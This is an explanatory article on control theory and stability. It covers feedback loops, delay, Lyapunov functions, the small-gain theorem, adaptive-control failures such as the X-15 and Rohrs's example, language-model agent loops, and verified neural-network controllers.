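# Control theory applied to neural networks and systems of language-model agents

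## Feedback, stability and safety margins explained

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies systems whose output feeds back into their input. In a home with a thermostat, for example, the heater warms the room, and the room's temperature determines whether the heater switches on or off. Engineers study whether an error in such a system dies out, persists or grows, and how to redesign the system so that errors die out. The discipline emerged in the 1940s, largely from work on electronic amplifiers, and from the late 1950s it absorbed a second set of methods from mechanics. Researchers now also apply it to learned systems, including neural networks that steer machines, models retrained on data they have influenced, and groups of language models that check and instruct one another.

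"Control" in this tradition means regulation by feedback. Åström and Murray (2008), in their widely used textbook *Feedback Systems*, describe feedback as a connection of two or more systems in which each influences the other. Their early example is the governor on a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning balls swings outward, a linkage closes the throttle, and the engine slows. Feedback can hold a speed steady under changing loads, even when the parts are imprecise. It can also cause oscillation or runaway growth, even when every part works as designed. Ordinary reasoning from cause to effect is a poor guide to which will happen, because each system's output affects the other, so control theory uses mathematics to predict the behavior.

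### A loop in one line

The simplest feedback loop is x(t+1) = a·x(t), where t counts steps, a is a fixed number, and x(t) is the state at step t, which here is a single number. A system's state is the information that, together with future inputs, determines its future behavior. The state of the planets, for example, is their positions and velocities; their earlier history isn't needed.

If x is 0 it stays 0, so 0 is an equilibrium: a state that the system does not leave if undisturbed. Suppose a disturbance pushes x to 1. With a = 0.5 the next values are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. With a = −0.5 they have the same sizes and alternating signs. With a = 1 the disturbance stays for ever, and with a = 1.1 it reaches about 2.6 after ten steps. In general the loop multiplies the disturbance by a at every step, so the disturbance dies out exactly when |a| is below 1. The factor for one trip round the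 loop, here a, is the loop gain. An equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. (Åström and Murray call this *asymptotic* stability and keep the bare word for a weaker property, that the system stays nearby.)

Adding a constant moves the equilibrium but does not change its stability. The loop x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + 3 settles at 6, because 0.5·6 + 3 = 6 and any deviation from 6 halves at each step.

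Most systems need a list of numbers to describe their state. A matrix A then replaces the single number a, so x(t+1) = A·x(t). Each entry of A records how strongly one component of the state affects another one step later. A multiplies certain patterns of disturbance by a single number, called an eigenvalue of A, without changing their proportions. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, and the loop is stable when it is below 1.

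Two components that are each stable alone can become unstable when connected, so testing them separately can miss the problem. For example, two components might each keep 0.5 of their own deviation at every step and add 0.4 of the other's. If both start with the same deviation, it is multiplied by 0.9 at each step and slowly fades. If the 0.4 rises to 0.6, the factor becomes 1.1 and the deviation grows without limit, even though each component still keeps only 0.5 of its own deviation and would settle if it were alone.

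The spectral radius describes only a system's long-run behavior. Suppose that at each step the first quantity keeps half its deviation and adds ten times the second's, while the second's deviation halves. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the system is stable. Yet an initial error of 1 in the second quantity produces an error of 10 in the first at the next step, and the first is still off by 7.5 two steps later. Decisions based on the first quantity during this time would rely on a value with a large error.

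### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

In April 2011 the prices set by two booksellers on Amazon formed a feedback loop with a gain above 1. The biologist Michael Eisen (2011) recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how a member of his laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, and found two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the page for days and worked out the sellers' pricing rules. Once a day the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

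Each rule makes some sense alone. Profnath wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and needed a markup to cover buying one elsewhere if an order came in. Together the rules multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, on every trip round the loop, which doubled it roughly every three days. Early in the episode, Eisen saw bordeebook's price at $3,536,675.57. Eight more trips multiply that by 6.70, which closely matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

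The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. The drop changed the system's state but apparently did not fix the loop, since Anderson (2011) noted in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* that the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April. The old rules, followed exactly, would have taken the price from $217 straight to $275, so one of the sellers may have adjusted something. At the old gain, the price would have needed about 51 daily rounds to climb from $134.97 to its former peak.

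The price would have stopped rising if the product of the two factors had been below 1. With profnath's rule unchanged, bordeebook's markup would have had to be under 0.17%; with bordeebook's unchanged, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21%. The small-gain theorem extends this condition to a much wider class of systems. With a product below 1, the feedback would have been stable, but the price would have shrunk towards zero, which is the only equilibrium of two rules that only multiply.

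A price ceiling, the "sanity check" that Eisen noted was missing, would have limited the damage, but the price would still have climbed to the ceiling and stayed there. A better fix is to make the price depend partly on something outside the loop. If bordeebook had applied its markup to the average of profnath's price and a fixed $100 estimate of the book's cost, the loop gain would have fallen to 0.634, and bordeebook's price would have settled near $174 from any starting point.

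### The same correction, one step late

Late corrections can also make a loop unstable. Suppose a corrector subtracts 1.2 times the error x at each step, so that x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.2·x(t). The corrector overshoots a little, since subtracting 1.0 times the error would remove it exactly, but the loop gain is only −0.2 and the error shrinks quickly. If the corrector instead uses a reading that is one step old, the equation becomes x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.2·x(t−1). Both versions below start with an error of 1 at step 0 and no error before it.

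| Step | Corrected from x(t) | Corrected from x(t−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.008 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | −1.16 |
| 5 | −0.00032 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.000064 | 1.912 |
| 7 | −0.0000128 | 1.288 |

In the right-hand column, the error at step 2 is −0.2 and needs little correction. But the corrector is still using the error of 1 from step 1, so it subtracts another 1.2 and takes the error to −1.4. Later corrections in the other direction are also one step late, and the swings grow. The error's extremes are 1, −1.4, 1.912 and, at step 9, −2.552.

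Because of the delay, predicting the next value now requires both x(t) and x(t−1), so the state has two components. The resulting system has a pair of complex eigenvalues, which correspond to a swinging motion. Each eigenvalue has absolute value √1.2, about 1.095, so the swings grow by nearly 10% a step.

A stronger correction does not make up for delay. Suppose k is the strength of the correction, which was 1.2 above. Without delay, the error dies out for any k between 0 and 2. With one step of delay, the upper limit drops to 1, and it falls further with longer delays, following a known formula.

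### How to prove stability, and how much to trust it

Following a loop step by step shows what happens from one starting point. To cover all starting points at once, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and that falls along every path of the system. For x(t+1) = −0.2·x(t), x² works because each step multiplies it by 0.04. For a marble in a bowl with friction, the marble's energy works, and nobody has to solve for the marble's path. Åström and Murray point out that under certain conditions every stable system has a Lyapunov function, but finding it is difficult because there is no general recipe, and failing to find one doesn't prove that the system is unstable.

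Many systems recover from small disturbances but not from large ones. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which a system reaches the equilibrium. For x(t+1) = x(t)², the region of attraction of the equilibrium 0 is every x strictly between −1 and 1. A start at 0.9 shrinks to 0.81 and then 0.66, while a start at 1.1 grows to 1.21 and then 1.46. A Lyapunov function identifies a set of states guaranteed to lie within this region, but that set is sometimes a very small part of it. A test that applies only small disturbances cannot find the edge of the region.

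Real systems are disturbed continually. A system is input-to-state stable if bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations and the system settles when there is no disturbance. If x(t+1) = 0.8·x(t) + w(t), and the disturbance w never exceeds 0.1 in size, then x ends up within 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5 of zero. If 0.8 is replaced by 0.99, the bound becomes 10. The second loop is still stable, but deviations may be too large for it to be useful. The guarantee no longer holds if a disturbance exceeds the assumed bound.

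All of this assumes an accurate model of the system, but no model is perfectly accurate. A stability margin measures how much gain, delay or model error a loop can absorb before it becomes unstable. Without delay, the corrector becomes unstable at k = 2, so a gain of k = 1.2 can rise by a factor of 1.67 before reaching that limit, but a single step of delay makes the loop unstable. With k = 0.5, the gain can rise fourfold without delay, and the loop tolerates two steps of delay but not three. The lower gain corrects errors more slowly, since each undelayed step halves the error, while k = 1.2 cuts it to a fifth.

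Åström and Murray suggest gain margins of 2 to 5 as reasonable. They also describe a system that can tolerate either a 266-fold increase in gain or a large shift in timing, but still oscillates badly because a modest change in both at once would bring it to the edge of instability. A large margin against one kind of error therefore doesn't show that a system can tolerate several kinds together.

### Language-model agents as loops

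An agent is a language model that acts over several steps, usually with tools and memory. Unlike a model that answers one prompt and stops, it is in a feedback loop, because what it writes at one step becomes part of what it reads at the next. The model reads its context window, the text supplied to it at that step, and writes an action, such as a command to run a program. Surrounding software runs the program, adds the result to the context, perhaps saves a note to memory, and calls the model again. A checker, which may be a set of automatic tests or a second model, reviews the work and sends objections back the same way. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes this loop as a recurrence whose state is the context window plus any persistent memory. A false search result is then a disturbance. Control lag, the paper's term for the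 number of steps between detecting a fault and the correction reaching the model, is the delay in the table above.

The hard part of applying control theory to language-model agents is measuring error. A temperature error has an obvious size, but an error in a page of text does not, so somebody has to choose a measure before "the error shrank" means anything. Zhang and colleagues choose the distance from a set of states consistent with the goal, and count a run as stable if that distance is not expected to rise. This differs from returning to an equilibrium, since an agent that makes no progress would also count as stable. They offer the definition as a conceptual tool. Their benchmark figures show that the software around a model matters, though they do not measure loop gain. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% inside one such layer of software and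 55.4% inside another.

Other attempts also fall short of a complete stability guarantee. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) places memory, learning, tool use and interaction in one dynamical model and leaves more complete stability guarantees as the next step. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, treat a model's response time as a delay and its hallucinations, plausible but false outputs, as bounded disturbances. If the rest of the system is input-to-state stable, the deviations should then stay bounded. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem. The argument depends on the assumption that hallucinations are bounded, which only evidence about a particular model in a particular use can justify.

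### Stable is not the same as correct

A stable system returns to its equilibrium after a disturbance, even if that equilibrium is a bad one. For example, a thermostat whose sensor reads three degrees low will hold a room three degrees too warm, and if someone opens a window, it will bring the room back to the same wrong temperature. Proving stability with a Lyapunov function therefore doesn't show that the equilibrium is a good one.

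Some systems have several stable equilibria. Åström and Murray analyse a genetic switch in which two proteins each suppress the production of the other. The switch has two equally stable states, one with the first protein abundant and the second scarce, and the other with the reverse. The starting concentrations determine which state it reaches.

An agent that uses a checker depends on it as a thermostat depends on its temperature sensor. In *AgentLoop* (2026), a system for controlling agents that use tools, a verifier model reads the request, the current answer and a summary of the evidence. A flag value of 1 means that the verifier classifies the answer as complete and requests no further round of tool use. If that classification is wrong, the loop can stop on a wrong answer even though every component is working as designed.

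Agreement can keep a group from correcting a mistake. Suppose five agents exchange answers and, in each round, all adopt the majority's answer. If four start with a false answer and one with the true one, all five hold the false answer after one round. If one agent later finds the true answer, the other four outvote it, and the next round removes its correction just as it would remove an error. The same happens if two agents find the true answer together. The group leaves the false answer's region of attraction only if three of the five switch to the true answer at once.

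## What control engineers learned about adaptive systems, 1960s to 1990s

The feedback loops described so far assume exact numbers for the system being controlled, which engineers rarely have. An aircraft, for example, responds differently at each speed and altitude. From the 1960s, engineers worked on proving that a loop is stable using only rough bounds on those numbers. They also built controllers that measure the system and retune themselves while running, but these controllers were much harder to make safe.

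### Stability from two numbers

The gain of a component is the largest factor by which it can multiply the size of a signal. The small-gain theorem states that if two stable components with gains g1 and g2 feed each other, and g1·g2 is below 1, the loop is stable even if nothing else is known about them. In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, Zames (1966) sought stability conditions that engineers could check on the components with the loop open, without assuming that the components are linear or stay the same over time.

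The proof is short. Let ‖x‖ be the size of a signal x up to some time T, for example the square root of the sum of its squares. A disturbance d enters at the first component, which also receives the second component's output z, so its total input is e = d + z. The first component's output is at most g1·‖e‖ in size, and the second multiplies that by at most g2. Therefore

‖e‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + ‖z‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + g1·g2·‖e‖, which gives ‖e‖ ≤ ‖d‖ / (1 − g1·g2).

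The last step is valid only if g1·g2 is below 1. The bound doesn't depend on T, so it holds for all time, and a bounded disturbance can cause only a bounded deviation.

The test never passes an unstable loop, but it fails many stable ones because it uses only the sizes of signals, not their signs or timing. In the earlier example, two components each keep 0.5 of their own deviation and add some fraction of the other's. If the fraction is 0.4, each has a gain of 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, the product is 0.64, and the loop passes. If the fraction is 0.6, each gain is 1.2, the product is 1.44, and the loop fails, correctly, since it is unstable. If the second component instead subtracts 0.6 of the first's deviation, both gains are still 1.2 and the loop fails again. But this loop is stable, because its eigenvalues have absolute value √0.61, about 0.78, so every disturbance dies out.

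An engineer who knows the sign can reach a less cautious answer than one who knows only a bound on the gain. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* proves that a modified version of the small-gain condition is necessary as well as sufficient when the loop must stay stable for a whole class of unknown components. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994) later generalized the theorem using input-to-state stability, which also accounts for each component's initial state.

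### Optimal, with almost no margin

By the 1970s, engineers had another systematic method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The designer writes down a linear model with random noise and derives the controller that minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort. When the controller can measure the whole state, the optimal design is guaranteed to stay stable if the gain changes by a factor of two. Most real controllers have to estimate the state from noisy measurements, and nobody had established what stability margin was guaranteed in that case. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margin is guaranteed.

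Doyle's counterexample has two state variables, one input and one measurement. The design depends on a weight q, which sets how much deviations matter, and on the intensity σ of the random disturbances. If the true gain at the input is m times the modeled gain, the loop can be stable only if m is below 1 + 1/(d·f), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). With q = σ = 1, a gain 6% higher than modeled makes the loop unstable. With q = σ = 10,000, the limit is about 0.01% above the modeled gain, and a gain 1% too low also makes the loop unstable. By comparison, Åström and Murray suggest a margin of a factor of 2 to 5.

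The state estimator is the weak point because it uses the modeled gain to predict the effect of each control action. If that gain is slightly wrong, the estimate is wrong too, and an aggressive controller acts strongly on it. Larger q and σ made the design more sensitive to such errors, although engineers had often treated such changes as ways to reduce sensitivity. Doyle concluded that LQG designers have to test the margins of each design.

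### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

An adaptive controller changes its own parameters as it runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) traces the field back seven decades. One demanding early trial was on the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft. The pressure of the airflow on its control surfaces ranged from almost nothing at the top of a flight to 1,889 pounds per square foot, so a gain that suited one altitude was wrong at another.

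One of the three X-15s carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96. It raised its gain until the loop just began to oscillate, then adjusted the gain to keep that oscillation small. The high gain made the aircraft respond to the pilot in nearly the same way across flight conditions, and the designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data. But the controller deliberately operated close to instability and depended on measuring the oscillation correctly.

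NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the system was highly reliable over 65 flights and provided better damping during re-entry than the fixed-gain system. It also describes two flights on which large commands saturated the electronics and masked the small oscillation. The gain rose past the critical value, the control loop became unstable, and the pilot briefly lost control in roll.

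On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams died on the last of these flights. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, an electrical disturbance during the climb distracted him and degraded control. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at 230,000 feet and five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, but the MH-96 then began to oscillate, and the oscillation kept the system from lowering its gain as the air thickened. The aircraft broke up under forces above 15 g.

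The accident board attributed the loss of heading to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, and the break-up to the adaptive system. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr put more weight on other failures. The trouble started with arcing in an experiment that nobody had tested for flight conditions, and ground controllers kept reassuring Adams despite clear signs of malfunction. Barshi, Statler and Orr found no evidence of vertigo during the boost or the experimental maneuvers. They agree with the board about the break-up. The oscillation began seven seconds after the spin stopped, and the aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later. Switching the MH-96 off would probably have prevented the oscillation.

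Both accounts attribute the break-up to the adaptive system and the spin mainly to other causes. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace up to that time to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Engineers did not abandon the idea, and NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes how the adaptive controller for the Space Launch System, a large rocket, borrows from it.

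### Rohrs's counterexample

The MH-96 had no proof of stability. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved stability for newer adaptive controllers, under assumptions that included knowing the relative degree of the plant (the system under control). The relative degree is roughly the number of stages of lag between the plant's input and its output. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) objected in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that every physical system has further, faster lags that no model includes.

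The journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), tests this on a small simulated plant. The plant's main part is the lag 2/(s+1), where s stands for the rate of change. A steady input of 1 brings its output to 2, with a time constant of one second. This lag is in series with a well-damped one about fifteen times faster, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which the design ignores. The controller sets the plant's input to k_r·r + k_y·y, where r is the command and y is the measured output. It adjusts k_r and k_y so that y follows a reference model, 3/(s+3). Without the fast lag, k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1 would match that model exactly.

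| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable within 72 seconds |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | output appears to settle, then unstable within 560 seconds |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | output appears to settle, then unstable within 1,120 seconds |

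The slow failures come from the adjustment rule. Each parameter changes at a rate proportional to the error times the signal it multiplies. A sinusoidal disturbance of amplitude a at the output appears in both the error and y, so their product contains a²·sin²(ωt). That term is never negative and averages a²/2, so k_y drifts in one direction for as long as the disturbance lasts. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure, and halving its amplitude makes the drift take four times as long.

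Without the fast lag, the loop would be stable for every k_y below zero, so the drift could not destabilize it. The lag introduces a limit, which a standard stability test puts at k_y = −17.0. A fixed controller with k_y = −1 would have a gain margin of 17, and no bounded disturbance could make it unstable. The adaptive controller's own adjustments moved k_y to the limit while its output looked normal.

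Rohrs and colleagues traced the problem to the infinite gain of the adjustment mechanism, which can turn a bounded error into an unbounded parameter. The small-gain theorem can't be used to prove that a loop containing such a component is stable, but the loop may still be stable. The undelayed corrector of the previous section also has an infinite-gain component, because it accumulates its corrections, yet its errors die out.

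### The objection and the remedies

The first run in the table does look contrived. Rohrs and colleagues chose 16.1 radians per second because at that frequency the loop's lag turns a correction into a push in the wrong direction. They also made the command large so that the failure would appear within a reasonable simulation time. The last two runs look less contrived because the disturbance is either at an ordinary frequency or constant.

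Karl Johan Åström, in a commentary printed after Rohrs and colleagues' article, accepted the simulations but explained them differently. A constant command contains only enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two. In this plant, every pair with k_r + k_y = 0.5 holds the output exactly at a constant command, including 1.5 and −1, or 10.5 and −10. Constant data fit all these pairs equally well, so even a tiny disturbance can move the parameters along this line until they reach values that make the system unstable.

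Åström recommended a command that varies enough to determine both parameters, at a low enough frequency for the model to be accurate and with enough amplitude to outweigh the disturbances. The table's second run fits this account. If the command is not informative, the controller can add small test signals or stop adapting. Åström's rule was "don't fit a model to bad data." However, test signals disturb the system that the controller is supposed to keep steady. Rohrs and colleagues also warned that even when the signals are informative, the controller may tolerate only extremely small model errors.

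Other remedies change the adjustment rule. A dead zone stops adjusting the parameters whenever the error is small enough that disturbances alone could have caused it. This stops the drift but leaves small errors uncorrected, and it fails if the disturbance exceeds the assumed size. Projection keeps the parameters within a chosen range. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that projection keeps all signals bounded for a specified class of neglected dynamics, and demonstrates this on Rohrs's example. Bounded signals may still oscillate, and the range has to include a good controller and exclude the unstable ones.

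Slower adaptation gives the fast lags time to settle between adjustments, but it does not stop the drift on its own. At a tenth of the rate, k_y takes about ten times as long to reach −17. The controller also takes longer to respond when the plant itself changes.

Using any of these remedies well requires some knowledge that adaptation was supposed to make unnecessary, such as the size of the disturbances or the speed of the neglected lags. The remedies also did not at first give designers margins they could calculate in advance. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, a later MIT thesis, describes usable margins as a long-standing open problem and offers a solution for linear plants whose full state the controller can measure.

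### Neural networks enter the loop

Apart from the aircraft, the plants discussed so far are linear. In *Identification and Control of Dynamical Systems Using Neural Networks* (1990), Narendra and Parthasarathy extended the adaptive framework to nonlinear plants. In the linear version, the next output is a weighted sum of past outputs and inputs, and the controller learns the weights. They replaced the sum with a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, and trained it by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. Neural networks could serve as the plant model, the controller, or both.

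A model can predict the plant's next output from the plant's measured past outputs or from the model's own past predictions. In the second case, the model's prediction errors feed into its later predictions. Narendra and Parthasarathy preferred the first method because it makes stable rules for adjusting the model easier to find.

They showed in simulations that the schemes were practical, but stated the assumptions they had to make. A limited number of past measurements must be enough to reconstruct the plant's state. The plant must be invertible, so that some input produces the desired output, and some fixed setting of the controller's weights must achieve the goal. They wrote that rigorous solutions would need considerable progress in nonlinear control theory.

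Approximation theorems could show that a suitable network exists, but not that training would find it or that the loop would remain stable while the weights were changing. The proofs for linear systems relied on the output depending linearly on the unknown parameters, which is not true of the inner weights of a multilayer network. Practical proofs for trained networks came mainly after 2017. Åström's point about uninformative data applies even more strongly to networks. Rohrs's controller had two parameters and one line of settings that could not be distinguished under a constant command, while a network with a thousand weights can have a vast range of such settings.

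## Proving that a loop containing a neural network is stable, 2017 to 2026

Narendra and Parthasarathy put neural networks into control loops in 1990 but had no general way to prove the loops stable. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that can prove a statement about a network for every input in a given range. They tried it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In the 2026 competition, three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of about two minutes per question.

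Those questions concern the output of a single pass through a network, such as which turn it recommends for a given range of positions and speeds. A stability proof also has to cover repeated passes, in which each output changes the next input.

### How much a network can amplify a change

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most it can amplify a change in its input. It is the smallest L for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs. If the network outputs zero for a zero input, L also bounds its gain, and an engineer can use that bound in the small-gain theorem.

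Many networks alternate between multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix and applying a simple function to each number, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU never amplifies a change, and a matrix amplifies it by at most the matrix's norm, so multiplying the norms of all the matrices gives an upper bound on L. This bound is often far too high because it is calculated as if each layer received changes in the direction it amplifies most.

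For example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. The first layer copies x to two units and has norm √2. The second subtracts one unit from the other and also has norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. For ten such ramps composed, the product is 1,024, while the true constant is still 1.

Semidefinite programming can tighten the bound. A semidefinite program searches for coefficients that make a quadratic expression non-negative everywhere, and computers can solve such problems reliably at moderate sizes. Suppose the ramp's input changes by d and its two ReLU outputs change by p and q, so that the final output changes by p − q. A ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and never by more, so p(d − p) and q(d − q) are both at least 0. It is also true that

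d² − (p − q)² = 2p(d − p) + 2q(d − q) + (d − p − q)².

No term on the right can be negative, so |p − q| is at most |d| and L is at most 1. The semidefinite program finds the coefficients, here 2 and 2, that prove the smallest possible L.

This method still overestimates the Lipschitz constant of some networks, because it treats each ReLU separately. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the semidefinite program gives 2 because its constraints allow both units to respond fully to the same change. The quadratic expression also has a variable for every neuron, so the program is slow to solve for large networks.

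### Sector constraints

A bound on a network's gain limits the size of its output but not its sign, which can make a stability proof impossible. For example, the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) is unstable if u stays at 0. If a network sets u to a value that is always between −0.6x and −0.2x, the next state lies between 0.5x and 0.9x, so the loop is stable. But the gain bound |u| ≤ 0.6|x| only guarantees that the next state lies between 0.5x and 1.7x, which allows growth.

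A sector constraint keeps the sign by requiring the graph of a function to lie between two straight lines, here −0.6x and −0.2x. Adding 1.1x to each gives a next state between 0.5x and 0.9x. Each step therefore cuts x² to at most 0.81 of its previous value, so x² is a Lyapunov function. The proof uses nothing else about the network, so it holds for any number of layers and any weights that keep the output in the sector.

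With more variables, nobody can read off the answer this way, so engineers write the sector as a quadratic constraint. Here it is (u + 0.2x)(u + 0.6x) ≤ 0, because u lies between the two lines exactly when the factors have opposite signs or one is zero. The proof is then an identity:

0.81x² − (1.1x + u)² = 3.5(u + 0.2x)² − 4.5(u + 0.2x)(u + 0.6x).

The constraint makes the right-hand side non-negative, so the new x² is at most 0.81 times the old one. For a real network, engineers write a constraint for each neuron and use a semidefinite program to search for the coefficients and the Lyapunov function together.

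Sector bounds often hold only near the equilibrium. Suppose the network outputs u = −0.4x, but the motor can deliver at most 0.5 in either direction. The delivered u stays in the sector only while |x| is at most 2.5, so the proof covers only those states. The true region of attraction is twice as wide, extending to |x| = 5, where the motor's full effort cancels the plant's growth of 0.1x. Widening the sector toward −0.1x would certify almost all of this region, but the guaranteed rate of convergence would be much slower.

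The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists semidefinite programming among the methods that typically scale poorly because they make little use of the parallel processing of graphics processors. A quadratic Lyapunov function also limits the certified region to an ellipsoid. A neural network can represent many more shapes, which is one reason to learn the Lyapunov function too.

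### Learning a controller together with its proof

In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train two networks together, a controller u(x) and a candidate Lyapunov function V(x). They assume a known equilibrium x* and an exact model f of the plant, so that x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(x(t))). They choose a threshold ρ and a box B around x*, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. They try to certify the part of B where V is below ρ.

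The form of V can guarantee, without any checking, that it is zero at x* and positive everywhere else. For example, |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + c·‖x − x*‖ has the property for any network φ and any positive c. Two conditions remain, and they must hold for every state x in the region:

1. V at the next state is at most (1 − κ)·V(x), where κ is a fixed positive number that sets the speed of convergence.
2. The next state is still in B.

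If both hold, the next state is also in the region, so the conditions apply to it too. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, and the state converges to x*. The second condition is necessary because nobody has checked V outside B.

Training could satisfy both conditions trivially by making V so large that it falls below ρ at almost no state. To prevent this, Shi and colleagues sample random states in the box and add a penalty when too few of them are in the region.

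Earlier methods trained on counterexamples, which are states in the region that break one of the conditions. A common search starts from many states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that worsens the violation, while keeping it inside the region. The training program then adjusts both networks to remove the violations and searches again. Even when the search finds no counterexamples, it may have missed some, so a separate program has to prove that the conditions hold.

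### How α,β-CROWN checks every state

That program is often α,β-CROWN, a neural-network verifier that computes guaranteed bounds on a function over a box of inputs. Suppose it has to prove that F(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.1 is positive for every x from −1 to 1. The true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0. If it bounds each term separately, ReLU(x) is at least 0 and −0.5x is at least −0.5, which shows only that F is at least −0.4 and doesn't prove that F is positive.

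α,β-CROWN encloses each ReLU between straight lines and carries these lines through the whole calculation. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU. With α = 0 the bound on F is still −0.4, but with α = 0.5 the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.1, which proves the claim. The program can tune α to tighten the bound.

Splitting the box also works. The ReLU is exactly 0 on the half from −1 to 0 and exactly x on the half from 0 to 1, so the bound is 0.1 on both halves. Branch-and-bound repeats this step. It bounds each box, discards those it has proved, and splits the rest. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The run ends with a proof, a counterexample, or no answer within the time limit.

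For a Lyapunov proof, F combines the plant model, the controller and V. The verifier accepts only boxes as input, but the region where V(x) < ρ has a curved boundary. Li and colleagues therefore check that every point x in the whole box either has V(x) ≥ ρ or satisfies both conditions.

Near the equilibrium, V and its decrease both approach zero, and a numerical check needs some tolerance. One of Li and colleagues' code examples has κ = 0.1 and lets V exceed its target by up to a millionth. Such a check can show that V falls to about 0.00001, but not that it reaches zero. Their continuous-time method also leaves out a small neighborhood of the equilibrium, and proves that every path from the certified region enters that neighborhood.

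### Training for the verifier, and the results

Training on counterexamples removes violations at individual points, but the verifier works with bounds over boxes. A network can therefore satisfy the conditions everywhere and still have bounds so loose that verification takes hours. Shi and colleagues train on the bounds. The training data are boxes that together cover B, and the loss is the amount by which each box's bound falls short of proving the conditions. After each pass through the data, the program splits every box on which it could not prove the conditions, along the variable that lowers the loss most. The final verification starts from these boxes instead of B.

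They compare the results with those of Lujie Yang and colleagues (2024), who trained on counterexamples. Region sizes are estimated volumes in each system's own units, so they are comparable only within a row. The last column gives the new region's volume divided by the volume of the box B.

| System | State variables | Yang: time, region | Shi: time, region | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
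| Inverted pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s, 239 | 1.8 s, 505 | 88% |
| Inverted pendulum, small torque | 2 | 25 s, 187 | 2.2 s, 458 | 79% |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 39 s, 18.3 | 3.0 s, 20.8 | 58% |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 34 s, 10.5 | 3.6 s, 14.0 | 39% |
| Inverted pendulum, estimated state | 4 | 94 s, 6.26 | 5.3 s, 12.2 | 52% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | none | 2.7 s, 1.35 | 8% |
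| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | none | 16 s, 47.0 | 0.9% |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h, 3.29 | 49 s, 54.4 | 1.0% |
| 2D quadrotor, estimated state | 8 | 8.9 h, 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |

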